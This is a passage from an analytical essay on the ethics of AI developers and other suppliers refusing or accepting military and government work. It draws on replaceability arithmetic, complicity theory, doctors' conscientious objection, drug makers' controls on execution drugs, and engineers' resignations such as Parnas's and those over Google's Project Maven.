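Replaceability is how far another supplier would do the same job if this one refused. A simple subtraction expresses it:

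difference made = harm if the developer supplies − harm if its substitute supplies

A positive result means that supplying makes things worse, a negative result means that it prevents harm, and zero means that the choice makes no direct difference.

In this invented example, an army uses a target-recognition model to check 100 possible targets a month, and each false identification leads to one wrongful strike. Developer A's model is wrong 2% of the time, which leads to 24 wrongful strikes a year. Rival developer B's model is wrong 5% of the time, which leads to 60. If B would take over at once when A refuses, A would prevent 36 wrongful strikes a year by supplying. But if B's model is wrong only 1% of the time, it would lead to 12 a year. Supplying would then add 12 wrongful strikes, so A should refuse.

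Now suppose B takes some months to arrive. Until then the army's analysts work by hand and check only 20 targets a month. They are wrong 5% of the time, so they cause one wrongful strike a month. The table shows how many wrongful strikes A adds (+) or prevents (−) in the first year by supplying.

| B's error rate | B arrives at once | After 6 months | After 9 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
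| 1% | +12 | +12 | +12 | +12 |
| 2% | 0 | +6 | +9 | +12 |
| 5% | −36 | −12 | 0 | +12 |

With the worse substitute, each month of delay means one wrongful strike instead of five. If the delay lasts nine months, refusing and supplying lead to the same number of wrongful strikes. With any longer delay, A does less harm by refusing, even though B's model is much worse than its own. But a delay can also make refusing more harmful. If the analysts kept checking 100 targets a month by hand and got 8% wrong, a six-month wait for B would raise the number of wrongful strikes that A could have prevented by supplying its model from 36 to 54.

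The sum counts wrongful strikes but leaves out what rightful ones achieve, including any soldiers' lives they save, so it may make an army that strikes less often look better than it is. It also keeps the number of targets the same after a model is introduced, although a more accurate model might lead commanders to strike more often.

A's guess about B is the weakest input. Developers have a motive to believe that their rivals are careless, and B probably thinks the same of A. If both reason this way, both supply, and each sees itself as the one preventing harm. The Department has moved most of its classified work from Claude to other models. To test a guess like A's in this case, outsiders would need to know the error rates of Claude and its replacements, and nobody has published them for the tasks that matter.

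The subtraction also assumes that one supplier takes another's place. When eight companies supply the same classified networks, several models may contribute to the same harm together. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes the resulting puzzle. If no single act changes the outcome, then under a theory in which only results matter, none of the acts seems wrong, even though together they do great harm.

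Glover has a partial answer. He imagines 100 bandits who each steal a villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates, so no villager notices any one bandit's theft and none of the bandits feels guilty. The villagers are as hungry as they were the week before, and Glover concludes that each bandit did a hundredth of the harm. This argument works for harms that build up gradually, such as a surveillance database that several suppliers add to, but not for a single contract that a rival would take over entirely.

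### When the supplier cannot see the use

George knows the purpose of a chemical weapons laboratory, whereas a language model can be used both to fill in travel forms and to rank targets. *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law* (Hajdin, 2024) discusses the nearest legal problem, in which a company legally sells generic goods, such as computer technology, at the market price, and the sale contributes to a crime. The seller's guilt is hard to establish because it has done nothing unusual.

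Ignorance is a limited defence. Lepora and Goodin hold contributors responsible for what they could have discovered and ought to have taken the trouble to discover, but not for what they had no possible way of knowing. Anthropic was doing roughly what this test requires when one of its executives reportedly asked Palantir whether Claude had played a part in the capture of Maduro.

A supplier on a classified network may have no way to learn how its system was used, but it is responsible for having signed a contract that left it unable to find out. In *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation, similarly argues that companies are only partly right when they say they can't control how customers use their tools, because they choose their clients, contracts and safeguards, and can sometimes cut off a customer's access. The institute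 asked Anthropic to explain how its systems had been used in the war with Iran, or to investigate if it didn't know, and to publish what it found.

Secrecy also weakens the replaceability argument. A developer that can't see what its model does can't estimate the harm of supplying it, let alone the harm a rival's model would do in the same job, so its claim that somebody worse would supply the military is a guess.

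Tracing a particular wrong to a particular supplier may also be impossible. Sluiter and Yau note that in a chaotic war, prosecutors may be unable to prove which arms dealer's weapons were used in which crime. They suggest that for atrocities it could be enough that a dealer supplied weapons despite the risk. This rule would suit AI on shared networks, but it could also make suppliers liable when their products played no part in a crime, and militaries use these models mostly for paperwork.

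### The human-rights standard

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies in every industry should look for human-rights risks in their business and deal with them. The principles are not a treaty. A company that causes or contributes to abuses should stop, and one whose products are only linked to abuses should use its leverage to end them.

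Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which a group of organisations and individuals signed in June, applies these principles to AI developers. The signatories say that companies must not enter into military contracts, or fulfil existing ones, if they cannot "meaningfully prevent or mitigate" the risks of abuse. They focus on the signing of contracts because companies may have little control afterwards. They cite Anthropic's dispute with the Department, and reports that Google and Amazon agreed to suspend their usual terms of service in contracts with the Israeli government.

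The rule makes no exception for replaceable suppliers, so a company that would be contributing to abuses can't excuse itself by saying that a rival would supply the customer anyway, any more than van Anraat could. Here the rule is closer to Kutz's view than to Gardner's.

Its difficulty is that "mitigate" could be read loosely enough that a usage policy and a few safeguards would satisfy it, and nearly every developer could sign, or so strictly that hardly any could put a general-purpose model on a network it can't monitor. The signatories take the strict view of targeting. They think neither a human in the loop nor guardrails built into a model can at present make AI-assisted targeting safe, and they want companies to stop supplying it. They also call on companies to refuse contracts with any military that commits "possible violations" of international law, which would rule out most armies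 that have recently fought a war.

The standard also has an internal tension, because a company linked to abuses is supposed to use its leverage, but one that has refused the contract has very little. The signatories would probably reply that a supplier has little real leverage over a classified operation either. Whether they are right depends on the contract's terms and how much the buyer needs the product.

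### What each choice implies

On every theory described here, a developer that refuses fully is not complicit in the military's wrongs, provided that the military doesn't get the product by another route. But refusing may not produce the best outcome. In the example where a bad substitute arrives at once, A's refusal leads to 36 more wrongful strikes. A has to defend refusing either by appealing to the wider effects that Glover lists or by Williams's claim that B is responsible for B's strikes.

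Under conditional participation, a developer doesn't contribute to the uses it forbids, as long as the limits hold, but it still contributes to the uses it allows. Anthropic forbade fully autonomous weapons, but Central Command reportedly used its models for target identification in Iran. If some of those strikes were wrong, Anthropic can't answer the charge of complicity in them by pointing to its two limits. Setting limits also shows that a company has thought about misuse, which makes it harder for the company to plead ignorance later.

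A company in this position can still argue that it is choosing the lesser evil. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to one wrong can be justified if it prevents a worse one, as when an aid agency supplies a warlord because people would otherwise starve. But they say the contribution is still a wrong, and that good intentions don't cancel it. A developer that makes this argument should be able to say which greater harm its participation prevents, and should withdraw if its participation no longer prevents that harm.

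Unconditional supply exposes a developer to the widest range of uses, including some that are lawful but wrong. The developer's best defence is that officials who answer to the public make the decisions and bear the main responsibility for them. That is true, and it makes the developer a contributor instead of a principal. But a contributor can still be complicit, since Lepora and Goodin require only that the supplier knew, or should have known, what it was helping with.

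The defence that someone else would supply the military helps this kind of supplier most, because a rival willing to accept the same clause would probably do much the same things with a similar model. It holds only while such rivals exist. If most developers insisted on limits, the one that didn't would be in van Anraat's position after 1984.

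## Physicians who refuse: abortion, assisted dying and executions

One AI developer's refusal hinders an army little while others are willing to sell, but much more if most of them refuse. Hospitals have faced the same problem since the 1960s and 1970s, when Britain and the United States legalised abortion and some doctors and nurses refused to take part. Medical ethicists have since worked out in some detail what someone who refuses owes the person they turn away. Doctors and drug companies have also refused to help with executions, where the customer is a government, as it is for AI developers that supply the military.

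### Three positions on refusal

In medicine, conscientious objection has a fairly narrow meaning. A clinician refuses a service that is legal, accepted by the profession and within the clinician's competence, because it conflicts with his or her core moral beliefs. Snyder Belousek (2026), in *Do not harm*, takes this definition from the bioethicist Mark Wicclair, along with a division of the debate into three positions:

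- Absolutism holds that clinicians have no duty to do anything against their conscience, and this includes telling patients about an option or referring them to someone who will provide it.
- Incompatibility holds that refusing lawful and accepted care is inconsistent with a clinician's professional obligations. People who can't provide it should work in another field.
- Compromise holds that clinicians may refuse if they tell patients what the options are, refer them elsewhere and treat them in an emergency. Most writers on the subject seem to hold some version of this.

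Absolutists have a good point about referral. A doctor who refers a patient for an abortion knowingly helps the patient to have one, which in Lepora and Goodin's terms is a small contribution. Even opponents of conscientious objection accept this. For a doctor who believes that abortion is murder, sending the patient to a colleague who will perform it is not a compromise.

Baergen and Skidmore (2024), in *Conscience at the End of Life*, recall that American doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people against their will between 1907 and 1963, under laws that 33 states had at various times. A doctor who refused to sterilise these patients, or to refer them to someone who would, was right. But a right to refuse without giving reasons also protects people whose reasons are bad, such as a nurse in the paper who won't give painkillers to an injured drunk driver because the driver has just killed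 a child.

*Doctors Have no Right to Refuse Medical Assistance in Dying* (Savulescu and Schuklenk, 2016) argues that refusing lawful care on grounds of conscience is incompatible with being a doctor. Patients have a right to lawful care that they want and that is in their interests. The state gives doctors a monopoly over procedures such as surgery, so patients can't legally get them from anyone else, whereas a customer can go to another shop if a shopkeeper won't stock something. Doctors chose the job, and medical schools have more applicants than places, so the schools can select people who will do all of it. Doctors who think a practice is wrong should argue with patients and campaign to change the law, but provide it in the meantime. Savulescu and Schuklenk hold their own convictions to the same standard. They think that refusing to donate one's organs after death is tantamount to killing,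 but they still want doctors to respect a patient's refusal.

Their practical evidence comes from Sweden and Finland, which give clinicians no right to refuse to take part in abortions and, they say, still have no trouble filling their medical schools. Rodger and Blackshaw (2020), who defend a right to object, reply in *Quotas* that Sweden has been short of midwives for years and that some women have had to travel up to 200 km to give birth. Neither side's evidence is strong, because midwives may be scarce for other reasons, such as pay, and we can't tell from the number of medical students who was put off applying.

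Snyder Belousek's reply, which he calls a "minimal" defence, tries to refute incompatibility with a single counterexample. Suppose a healthy patient asks to have his appendix removed so he can keep it in a jar. Physician A refuses because medicine aims at health, and doctors may not risk harming a patient for any other purpose. Physician B refuses because he believes it is wrong to harm anyone without need. A's refusal rests on professional norms and plainly fits a doctor's obligations. B acts on conscience, but he applies the same test and reaches the same answer, so his refusal must fit those obligations too. So conscientious refusal is sometimes compatible with a doctor's duties.

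Snyder Belousek's argument works but proves very little, because hardly anyone would make B take out the appendix. In abortion and assisted dying, the objector's conscience conflicts with what the profession accepts, and Savulescu and Schuklenk could limit their thesis to those cases without losing anything they care about. Snyder Belousek objects that counting a refusal as conscientious only when it conflicts with professional standards begs the question. That is a fair objection to the definition, but it doesn't extend his proof to abortion and assisted dying. He also leaves open whether an objector must inform patients and refer them, so his defence is consistent with compromise.

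Compromise has worked best in practice, but it has limits. In England, Portugal and Norway, clinicians may refuse to perform abortions, and according to Rodger and Blackshaw, it is generally accepted that women can still get them. In Italy, nearly 70% of gynaecologists object, and only about 60% of hospitals with obstetric and gynaecological services provide abortions. The Italian Committee for Bioethics argued that the data didn't show reduced access, since waiting times fell in some regions while the number of objectors rose. But later research found that women in areas with many objectors wait longer, travel further and often have to go to another region.

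Rodger and Blackshaw propose a quota on trainees who object, in the specialties where objection causes problems. They assume a health service can accommodate refusal up to a certain level, which is roughly what Rawls thought about pacifists refusing to serve in the army.

### Does a vendor owe what a doctor owes?

The argument for incompatibility depends on the licence. Developers don't need a licence to sell a language model, and no law stops a rival from supplying one when a developer declines. Savulescu and Schuklenk suggest that if doctors keep refusing, the state could allow other trained people to provide the service. The Department of War didn't need that remedy because it could sign contracts with other companies, and it did.

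A developer can still have a temporary monopoly that the law did not grant. Claude was reportedly the first large language model on classified networks, and staff who had built their work around it could not replace it in a day. This supports a duty to give notice before withdrawing, but hardly a duty to keep supplying.

The customers also differ in power. A patient may be ill, frightened and unsure whom else to ask, and a woman seeking an abortion usually has a legal deadline. The Department has lawyers and a huge budget, and it can use the Defense Production Act to compel its suppliers. Rules about refusing patients protect the weaker party, which in a defence contract is usually the supplier. Soldiers in the field are an exception, because they depend on tools they didn't choose and would suffer if one suddenly stopped working.

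The argument about choosing the job does carry over to AI developers. A company that won't do defence work shouldn't bid for defence contracts. This is a fair criticism of a developer that agrees to every use and objects later. It is weaker against Anthropic, whose two limits were already in its terms, so the Department knew what it was buying.

Savulescu and Schuklenk do admire one military objector, a US Navy nurse who refused to force-feed detainees at Guantanamo Bay, was threatened with a court martial and eventually returned to duty. They approve because force-feeding competent people who refuse it is not part of nursing, so the nurse had professional grounds for refusing and didn't need to appeal to conscience.

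Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons is partly a professional refusal of this kind. But nurses can cite standards that their profession wrote and that bind every hospital. AI developers have no professional body to write such standards, so a developer that refuses on professional grounds is mostly citing its own.

### Is there a counterpart to referral?

Doctors' duties under that compromise have rough equivalents for suppliers. To meet the duty to inform, a developer can tell its customer, before they sign a contract, which uses it forbids and where the model fails. The duty to treat emergencies becomes a duty not to cut off a model in the middle of a military operation. The equivalent of referral is helping the customer move to another supplier, as Anthropic offered to do.

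The Department needs time, its data in a usable form, and people who can explain how the old system worked. A literal referral would be useless to it because it already knows who sells language models.

An absolutist would say that this help makes the developer complicit in whatever the next supplier allows. For a developer with a few limits, the problem is milder than for a doctor. An abortion referral helps the patient get the very procedure the doctor objects to, whereas handing over a general-purpose system mostly supports work that Anthropic was glad to do, such as summarising reports. The handover would be much more like a referral if Anthropic's engineers helped a rival adapt its model for autonomous weapons. A developer that refuses all military work objects to everything another supplier would do for the military, but it usually has nothing to hand over.

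Baergen and Skidmore conclude that clinicians who refuse should explain their reasons, refer promptly and bear some of the cost. Anthropic did all three.

### Doctors and executions

Savulescu and Schuklenk's reasons for making doctors comply don't apply to executions, because the prisoner hasn't asked for the injection and it isn't in his interests. He is not the customer, and neither are the people a military targets.

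The American Medical Association forbids doctors to take part in executions. They may not pronounce the prisoner dead, although they may certify the death afterwards. This is a professional refusal, so it also applies to doctors who support the death penalty. The ban is weak in practice. Zivot (2012), in *The absence of cruelty is not the presence of humanness*, noted that only about 20% of American doctors belonged to the association, whose heaviest penalty is expulsion. Only 7 of the 35 states that then had the death penalty had written its guidelines into their own rules, and some states had barred medical boards from disciplining doctors who took part.

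States have therefore found some willing doctors and nurses, though not always good ones. *Lethal Injection Then and Now* (Lain, 2026) describes a doctor in Missouri whom patients had sued for malpractice more than twenty times, and who admitted he sometimes transposed numbers. Arizona hired a nurse with a suspended licence.

Lethal injection was poorly designed. For decades most states injected thiopental to anaesthetise the prisoner, then pancuronium bromide to paralyse him, then potassium chloride to stop his heart. In *Lethal Injection for Execution*, Zimmers, Sheldon and colleagues (2007) examined records from North Carolina and California to see whether the drugs worked as intended.

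In California, some prisoners kept breathing for up to nine minutes after a dose of thiopental that the state's expert said would stop nearly anyone's breathing within one. In North Carolina, adding potassium chloride made no significant difference to how quickly prisoners died, which took an average of 9.9 minutes without it and 9.0 minutes with it. Zimmers and colleagues concluded that some prisoners may have suffocated while awake and paralysed, unable to show that anything was wrong. They had data on only a few dozen executions and couldn't measure what any prisoner felt, so this is a serious possibility but unproven. They also found that the states had adopted the method without any prior research, whereas vets who put animals down follow tested guidelines.

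Bonchek (2007), a surgeon who opposes the death penalty, argued in *Lethal Injection* that the medical association was partly to blame for badly run executions, because its ban on physicians taking part had left the work to technicians of uneven ability using outdated drugs. Bonchek added that any qualified anaesthetist could suggest a more reliable method, and that a doctor who wanted to spare a prisoner pain was not behaving unethically.

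This is the older chemist's argument to George, except that the incompetent substitutes really existed. The evidence partly supports it. Texas and other states copied Oklahoma's protocol without consulting any more doctors. Stengle and Graczyk (2026) report in *Texas carries out nation's first execution since Christa Pike's failed lethal injection* that Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital in Tennessee on 30 September 2026. Her lawyers think the drug pooled in her arms without entering her bloodstream, which a skilled anaesthetist would probably have noticed.

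But Oklahoma had consulted a medical examiner and the head of an anaesthesiology department when it devised the method, so medical advice doesn't guarantee a good protocol. Prisoners on death row also often have poor veins, and even skilled staff can fail to insert an intravenous line.

Zivot, an anaesthetist, rejects Bonchek's argument altogether. He argues that a condemned prisoner isn't a doctor's patient, so the doctor has no duty of care that could justify being there. He adds that anaesthetics guarantee only that the prisoner looks calm, and that a doctor's presence reassures the public that the execution is civilised. I put less weight on his claim that doctors can't be shown to reduce suffering, since training can prevent a misplaced needle. His point about reassurance is stronger, and a similar concern applies to AI developers, because a company known for caution may make a military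 programme look safer than it is just by taking part.

### The drug makers

Pharmaceutical companies objected to executions for years without much effect. Abbott Laboratories wrote to state prison departments in 2001 asking them not to use its thiopental, but the departments could still buy it because nobody controlled where wholesalers sold it.

Hospira, the only American maker of thiopental, planned to move production to Italy after inspectors found problems at its North Carolina plant. The Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that none of the drug would be used in executions. Hospira couldn't give one, and it stopped making thiopental in January 2011, according to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011). The company said it had never condoned the use of its drug in executions. But the campaign group Reprieve said that Hospira had also sold prisons the other two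 drugs in the lethal injection sequence, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *Hospira kills production of death-row drug, Pentothal* (2011) reported. Hospira seems to have stopped because it couldn't meet Italy's demand, rather than because it objected to executions.

States turned to pentobarbital, a sedative made by the Danish company Lundbeck. At first Lundbeck did little more than Abbott had done. It wrote to Oklahoma to object, and a spokeswoman said the company couldn't legally control the use of its drug, according to Scientific American's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma*. But in July 2011, Lundbeck began to send pentobarbital through a single specialist pharmacy, check each order and turn down prisons in states that carried out executions. Buyers had to promise in writing not to resell the drug.

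Other companies adopted similar controls. Pfizer, which had bought Hospira in 2015, announced in May 2016 that it would sell seven products only to selected buyers and watch for breaches (Pfizer, 2016). Dyer (2016) reported in *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* that by then all 25 approved makers of drugs that a state might use in executions had declared their opposition. Like Anthropic, they objected to a use of their product and not to the whole institution, and they could do so without opposing the death penalty as such.

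Drug companies acted only partly out of conscience. Lain reports that investors withdrew $70 million from Mylan, another drug company, when it couldn't guarantee that its products would stay out of execution chambers. European governments did more. Britain banned exports of thiopental to the United States after learning that a London business was supplying executioners, and the European Union imposed export controls in December 2011. Gibson and Lain (2015), in *Death Penalty Drugs and the International Moral Marketplace*, conclude that these governments, rather than the industry's own norms, brought about the change. The timing supports their conclusion, since the companies' letters achieved almost nothing before Italy and Britain acted.

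The controls also affected people outside prisons. American anaesthetists could no longer get thiopental. Riley (2017), in *Navigating the new era of assisted suicide and execution drugs*, found that patients seeking a lawful assisted death had to turn to unregulated alternatives, as prisons had.

### How the states responded

Some states changed drugs at the last minute. In May 2011 Arizona announced a switch from thiopental to pentobarbital the day before it was due to execute Donald Beaty. His lawyers complained, in an appeal that Amnesty International quotes, that the state had ordered the pentobarbital eight months earlier. States also turned to new suppliers. According to Lain, Arizona bought drugs from a business at the back of a London driving school, and Missouri used a pharmacy with more than 1,800 regulatory violations.

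About half a dozen states got round the companies' conditions by deception. An official in Ohio told colleagues to say they were calling from the Department of Mental Health. McKesson, a large distributor, sued Arkansas in 2017, alleging that the state had used a doctor's licence to make an order look medical. A judge blocked the state from using the drug, but the state's supreme court overturned the ruling, and Arkansas executed four men in eight days. In Alvogen's 2018 case against Nevada, the court found that the state had acted in bad faith and barred it from using the company's drug, which expired while the state appealed.

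Many states also passed secrecy laws, often just after an embarrassing disclosure about their suppliers. In Arkansas, a person who recklessly reveals which company's drugs the state uses in executions can now face six years in prison. In November 2026 Indiana executed Jeffrey Weisheit although his lawyers and some state legislators had asked for a pause because of concerns about the drug supplier, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Jeffrey Weisheit Executed Despite Urging of Attorneys and State Lawmakers* (2026).

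These states secretly broke conditions that they or their sellers had agreed to. The Department of War openly asked Anthropic to remove its limits, which was at least more honest. But a supplier that can't see how its product is used depends on the buyer's honesty, whether it supplies pentobarbital or an AI model on a classified network.

### Did refusal reduce executions?

The Death Penalty Information Center, an American research group, keeps a count of executions.

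| Year | Executions in the US | Drug supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 98 | No controls |
| 2010 | 46 | Thiopental shortage begins |
| 2016 | 20 | Last approved maker adds controls |
| 2021 | 11 | Controls in force |
| 2025 | 47 | Controls in force |
| 2026, to 20 November | 39 | Controls in force |

More than half of the fall in executions from their 1999 peak came before the thiopental shortage. Juries were imposing fewer death sentences, and courts were delaying executions. Lawsuits had held up executions in California for five years by the time Hospira stopped making the drug, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demise of a death drug* (2011).

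The further fall to 20 is easier to connect to the drug makers. Eric Berger, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, points out that executions stopped in numerous states, often because of problems with lethal injection, even though the Supreme Court let states do almost as they liked. After that, the causes are harder to separate. California's governor suspended executions in 2019 because he opposed them, and the pandemic disrupted prisons and courts in 2020 and 2021. Ohio paused executions in 2019 over fears that its method caused a torturous death. That pause may be an indirect effect of refusal, since states had moved to substitute drugs when they couldn't get thiopental.

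Executions quadrupled in the four years after 2021 although the companies' controls were still in force. This is the best evidence of how little refusal can do against a determined government. Florida accounts for most of the increase. Under Governor Ron DeSantis it executed 19 people in 2025 and a record 20 by 19 November 2026, according to KSL's *Florida conducts record 20th execution of 2026* (2026). The rest of the country executed 28 people in 2025 and 19 in 2026 up to the same week. Since drug makers apply the same conditions everywhere, the differences between states must come mostly from politics and from how hard each state is willing to work to get the drugs.

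Refusal sometimes made things worse for prisoners. Arkansas scheduled seven executions in eleven days in 2017 because its drugs were about to expire and it wasn't sure of getting more. Lain, who opposes the death penalty, thinks the troubles with lethal injection have nonetheless helped discredit it by keeping it in the news and exposing what states will do to keep executing people. A Gallup poll after Pike's failed execution found support for the death penalty at 49%, the lowest since 1971 (Miller and Mesa, 2026, *Map of States With Most Executions*). If Lain is right, refusal works partly by making executions go badly, and it is hard to see how a company could choose that as a strategy.

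The drug makers had advantages that AI developers lack. All 25 of them refused, whereas eight companies have already agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The drug makers also had the support of European governments, and their customers were state prison departments rather than a national military. However, a small pharmacy can mix pentobarbital, while training a leading language model takes enormous resources. A united refusal by AI developers would therefore probably be harder to get round than the drug makers' was, although an army could still use models that developers have released for anyone to download.

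## Engineers who resigned, and Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

Engineers who build AI models can't refuse to sell them to the military, because they don't own them. Similarly, a drug company that objects to executions can stop selling to prisons, but its chemists can't. Engineers who object can leave, or stay and argue. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which is about what customers, employees and citizens do when an organisation gets worse.

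When leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to leave first, and they are often the ones who would have argued best. But managers listen to critics partly because the critics might leave, so voice works better when the threat of exit is credible. Loyalty keeps people arguing for longer, but it can also trap them. Hirschman had in mind the American officials who privately doubted the Vietnam War and stayed in their jobs. As the policy got worse, each of them felt more needed, while their colleagues got used to the dissent and learned to discount it.

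Hirschman also thought that some exits are never complete. Parents who move their child out of a bad state school still live among the people it educates. Similarly, an engineer who leaves a weapons project may still be affected by the weapon, which is a reason to leave publicly and keep arguing from outside.

### What the engineering codes ask

Three American professional bodies have codes that cover what engineers should do when they see danger. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers to put public safety first. If someone overrules their judgement and this endangers life or property, they must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. They must also tell a client when they think a project will fail. Members of the IEEE, the main body for electrical engineers, promise to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public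 or the environment. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) tells its members to report signs of risk and, if their leaders do nothing, to consider whistleblowing. Members should check their facts first, because a mistaken report can do harm.

In Hirschman's terms, the codes mainly call for voice, and none obliges an engineer to resign. They are also better suited to accidents than to weapons, since a missile is meant to do harm. The ACM's code comes closest to addressing this, as it requires the people responsible for a system to ensure that any intended harm is ethically justified. But it doesn't specify which wars or weapons meet that test, and two conscientious members could easily disagree.

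The codes are also hard to enforce. Most programmers don't need a licence, and the ACM, like the American Medical Association, can do little more to a member than expel them. In a 2018 experiment, Andrew McNamara and colleagues asked 168 software engineering students and professional developers what they would do in a series of ethical dilemmas. Telling some of them to consider the ACM's code made no observable difference to their answers.

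### David Parnas and missile defence

In May 1985 the Pentagon invited David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. Critics nicknamed the plan Star Wars. Panel members earned $1,000 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. Parnas was an unlikely dissenter because he had worked with the US Navy since 1971 and had led a project to rewrite a fighter jet's navigation and weapons delivery software. On 28 June he resigned, writing that he could not "in good conscience" go on taking the money, and enclosed eight short essays explaining why.

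The essays in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) start from a difference between software and other engineering. If a bridge is slightly heavier than planned, it will sag slightly more. Software has a huge number of separate states, and a tiny error in one of them can have an enormous effect. Programmers cannot check every state, so they make software reliable by using it in realistic conditions and fixing what goes wrong. Parnas recalled programmers flying out by helicopter to correct code on Navy ships.

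Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good grounds to trust missile defence software, though he didn't claim that it would certainly fail. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys, even though the enemy could change how both behaved on the day of the attack. It would run on a network that the attack might partly destroy. Nobody could test it realistically before a nuclear war, and the war would be over too quickly for anyone to correct it.

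He insisted that this was a technical judgement and that he had no general objection to weapons. Two years later, in the Peace Magazine interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he said he would not work on nuclear weapons for any country, but he did not rule out working on weapons precise enough to spare civilians. He agreed with Einstein that refusing all weapons work could sometimes put the world "in the hands of its worst enemies".

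Newspapers covered the resignation widely. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reported that Parnas testified to a congressional committee in December that "we could not trust it". Some other computer scientists were unconvinced. McCarthy (1985), one of the founders of AI research, complained in a letter that scientists who called the software impossible were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against the programme. This seems unfair to Parnas, who had spent more than eight years working on real-time software for military aircraft.

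The panel continued without Parnas. The Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) concluded that the software was feasible, but warned that this depended heavily on how the whole system was designed. The United States never built the shield that Reagan described. It is hard to say how much Parnas contributed to that outcome, because the weapons themselves had technical problems, the cost was enormous and the Cold War ended. He got a hearing that he probably would not have had as one panel member among several. He had expected to lose all his military contracts, but did not.

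Anthropic made the same kind of claim as Parnas when it said that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon answered Parnas by asking other experts. Its disagreement with Anthropic was harder to settle that way, because Anthropic also controlled the product.

### The three General Electric engineers

On 2 February 1976 Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned together from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California. All three were long-serving managers. Their reasons included the risk of a serious accident, the unsolved problem of nuclear waste and the spread of nuclear weapons.

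Bridenbaugh's reason was the most specific. He had been reviewing the Mark I, a compact containment structure that surrounded the reactor in many of the company's plants. New analysis in 1975 showed that if a reactor lost its coolant, steam rushing into a pool of water below would strain the structure in ways its designers hadn't allowed for. Bridenbaugh thought the plants should shut down while engineers worked out whether they were safe, but the owners kept them running.

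The three men then did almost everything Hirschman could have wanted from people who leave. They testified to Congress within weeks and campaigned for Proposition 15, a California ballot measure to restrict nuclear power. Voters rejected it by about two to one in June, but the state legislature had just passed milder laws, which stopped new nuclear plants there for decades. They also set up a consultancy and advised the makers of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant.

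Critics noted that the engineers belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a spiritual movement that was campaigning for the measure, and suspected that they had timed their departure to influence the vote. They probably had, but that doesn't show that they were wrong about the Mark I. Over the following years, regulators made the plants' owners strengthen the containments, but the owners had begun studying the problem before the resignations, so they might have had to do this anyway. Three Mark I reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, which made Bridenbaugh look prescient, but the containments failed in a different way from the one he feared, after the tsunami cut off the reactors' cooling.

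Two refusals in the 1940s were more plainly about weapons. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and he left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up the effort. In 1947 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published a letter refusing to send a copy of his wartime work to an engineer who wanted it for guided missiles. Neither refusal stopped the weapons work. Rotblat went on to help found the Pugwash conferences on nuclear disarmament and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995.

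### Project Maven

The Department of Defense launched Project Maven in 2017 to build software that could detect and classify objects in drone video, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. Google won an 18-month contract to work on it (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*). Press reports put the contract's initial value at about $9 million, a tiny sum for Google. The company said its software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive purposes.

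The project became public in March 2018. In April, according to *Tech workers revolt* (Eaves, 2018), more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They demanded that Google cancel its part in Maven and promise that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology".

About a dozen employees resigned. Laura Nolan, an engineer who left over the project, has since campaigned against autonomous weapons. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract, which expired in 2019.

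A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles, in which Google promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. He also said Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. Google adopted conditional participation, though its staff had asked for something close to full refusal. In October 2018 it also dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract called JEDI, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles.

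Maven continued to grow after Google left. Palantir became its main contractor, and Amazon and Microsoft also worked on it. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. Google's exit didn't stop the military from using AI to find targets. It may have slowed the project for a time, although nobody has published an estimate of the delay.

The protest showed that employees could make one of the world's largest companies give up a contract and accept written limits, but not whether giving up the contract did any good. If Google had stayed, its engineers might have built a more accurate system that misidentified fewer people, or won better rules for its use. Or they might have improved targeting while the Pentagon ignored their advice.

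The closest comparison is Microsoft, which faced a similar staff protest over the Pentagon's JEDI contract in the same year and refused to withdraw. Its president, Brad Smith, argued that the company should support the people who defend the country, and that working with the military would let it join the debate about using new technology responsibly. Microsoft won the contract in 2019, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 before anyone could judge how much influence the company had gained.

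A company can also have influence without a contract. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, on the advice of a board chaired by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt. A military can adopt principles more easily than it can give a supplier a veto, so this example is weak evidence of what Google could have gained by staying in Project Maven.

### How Google came back

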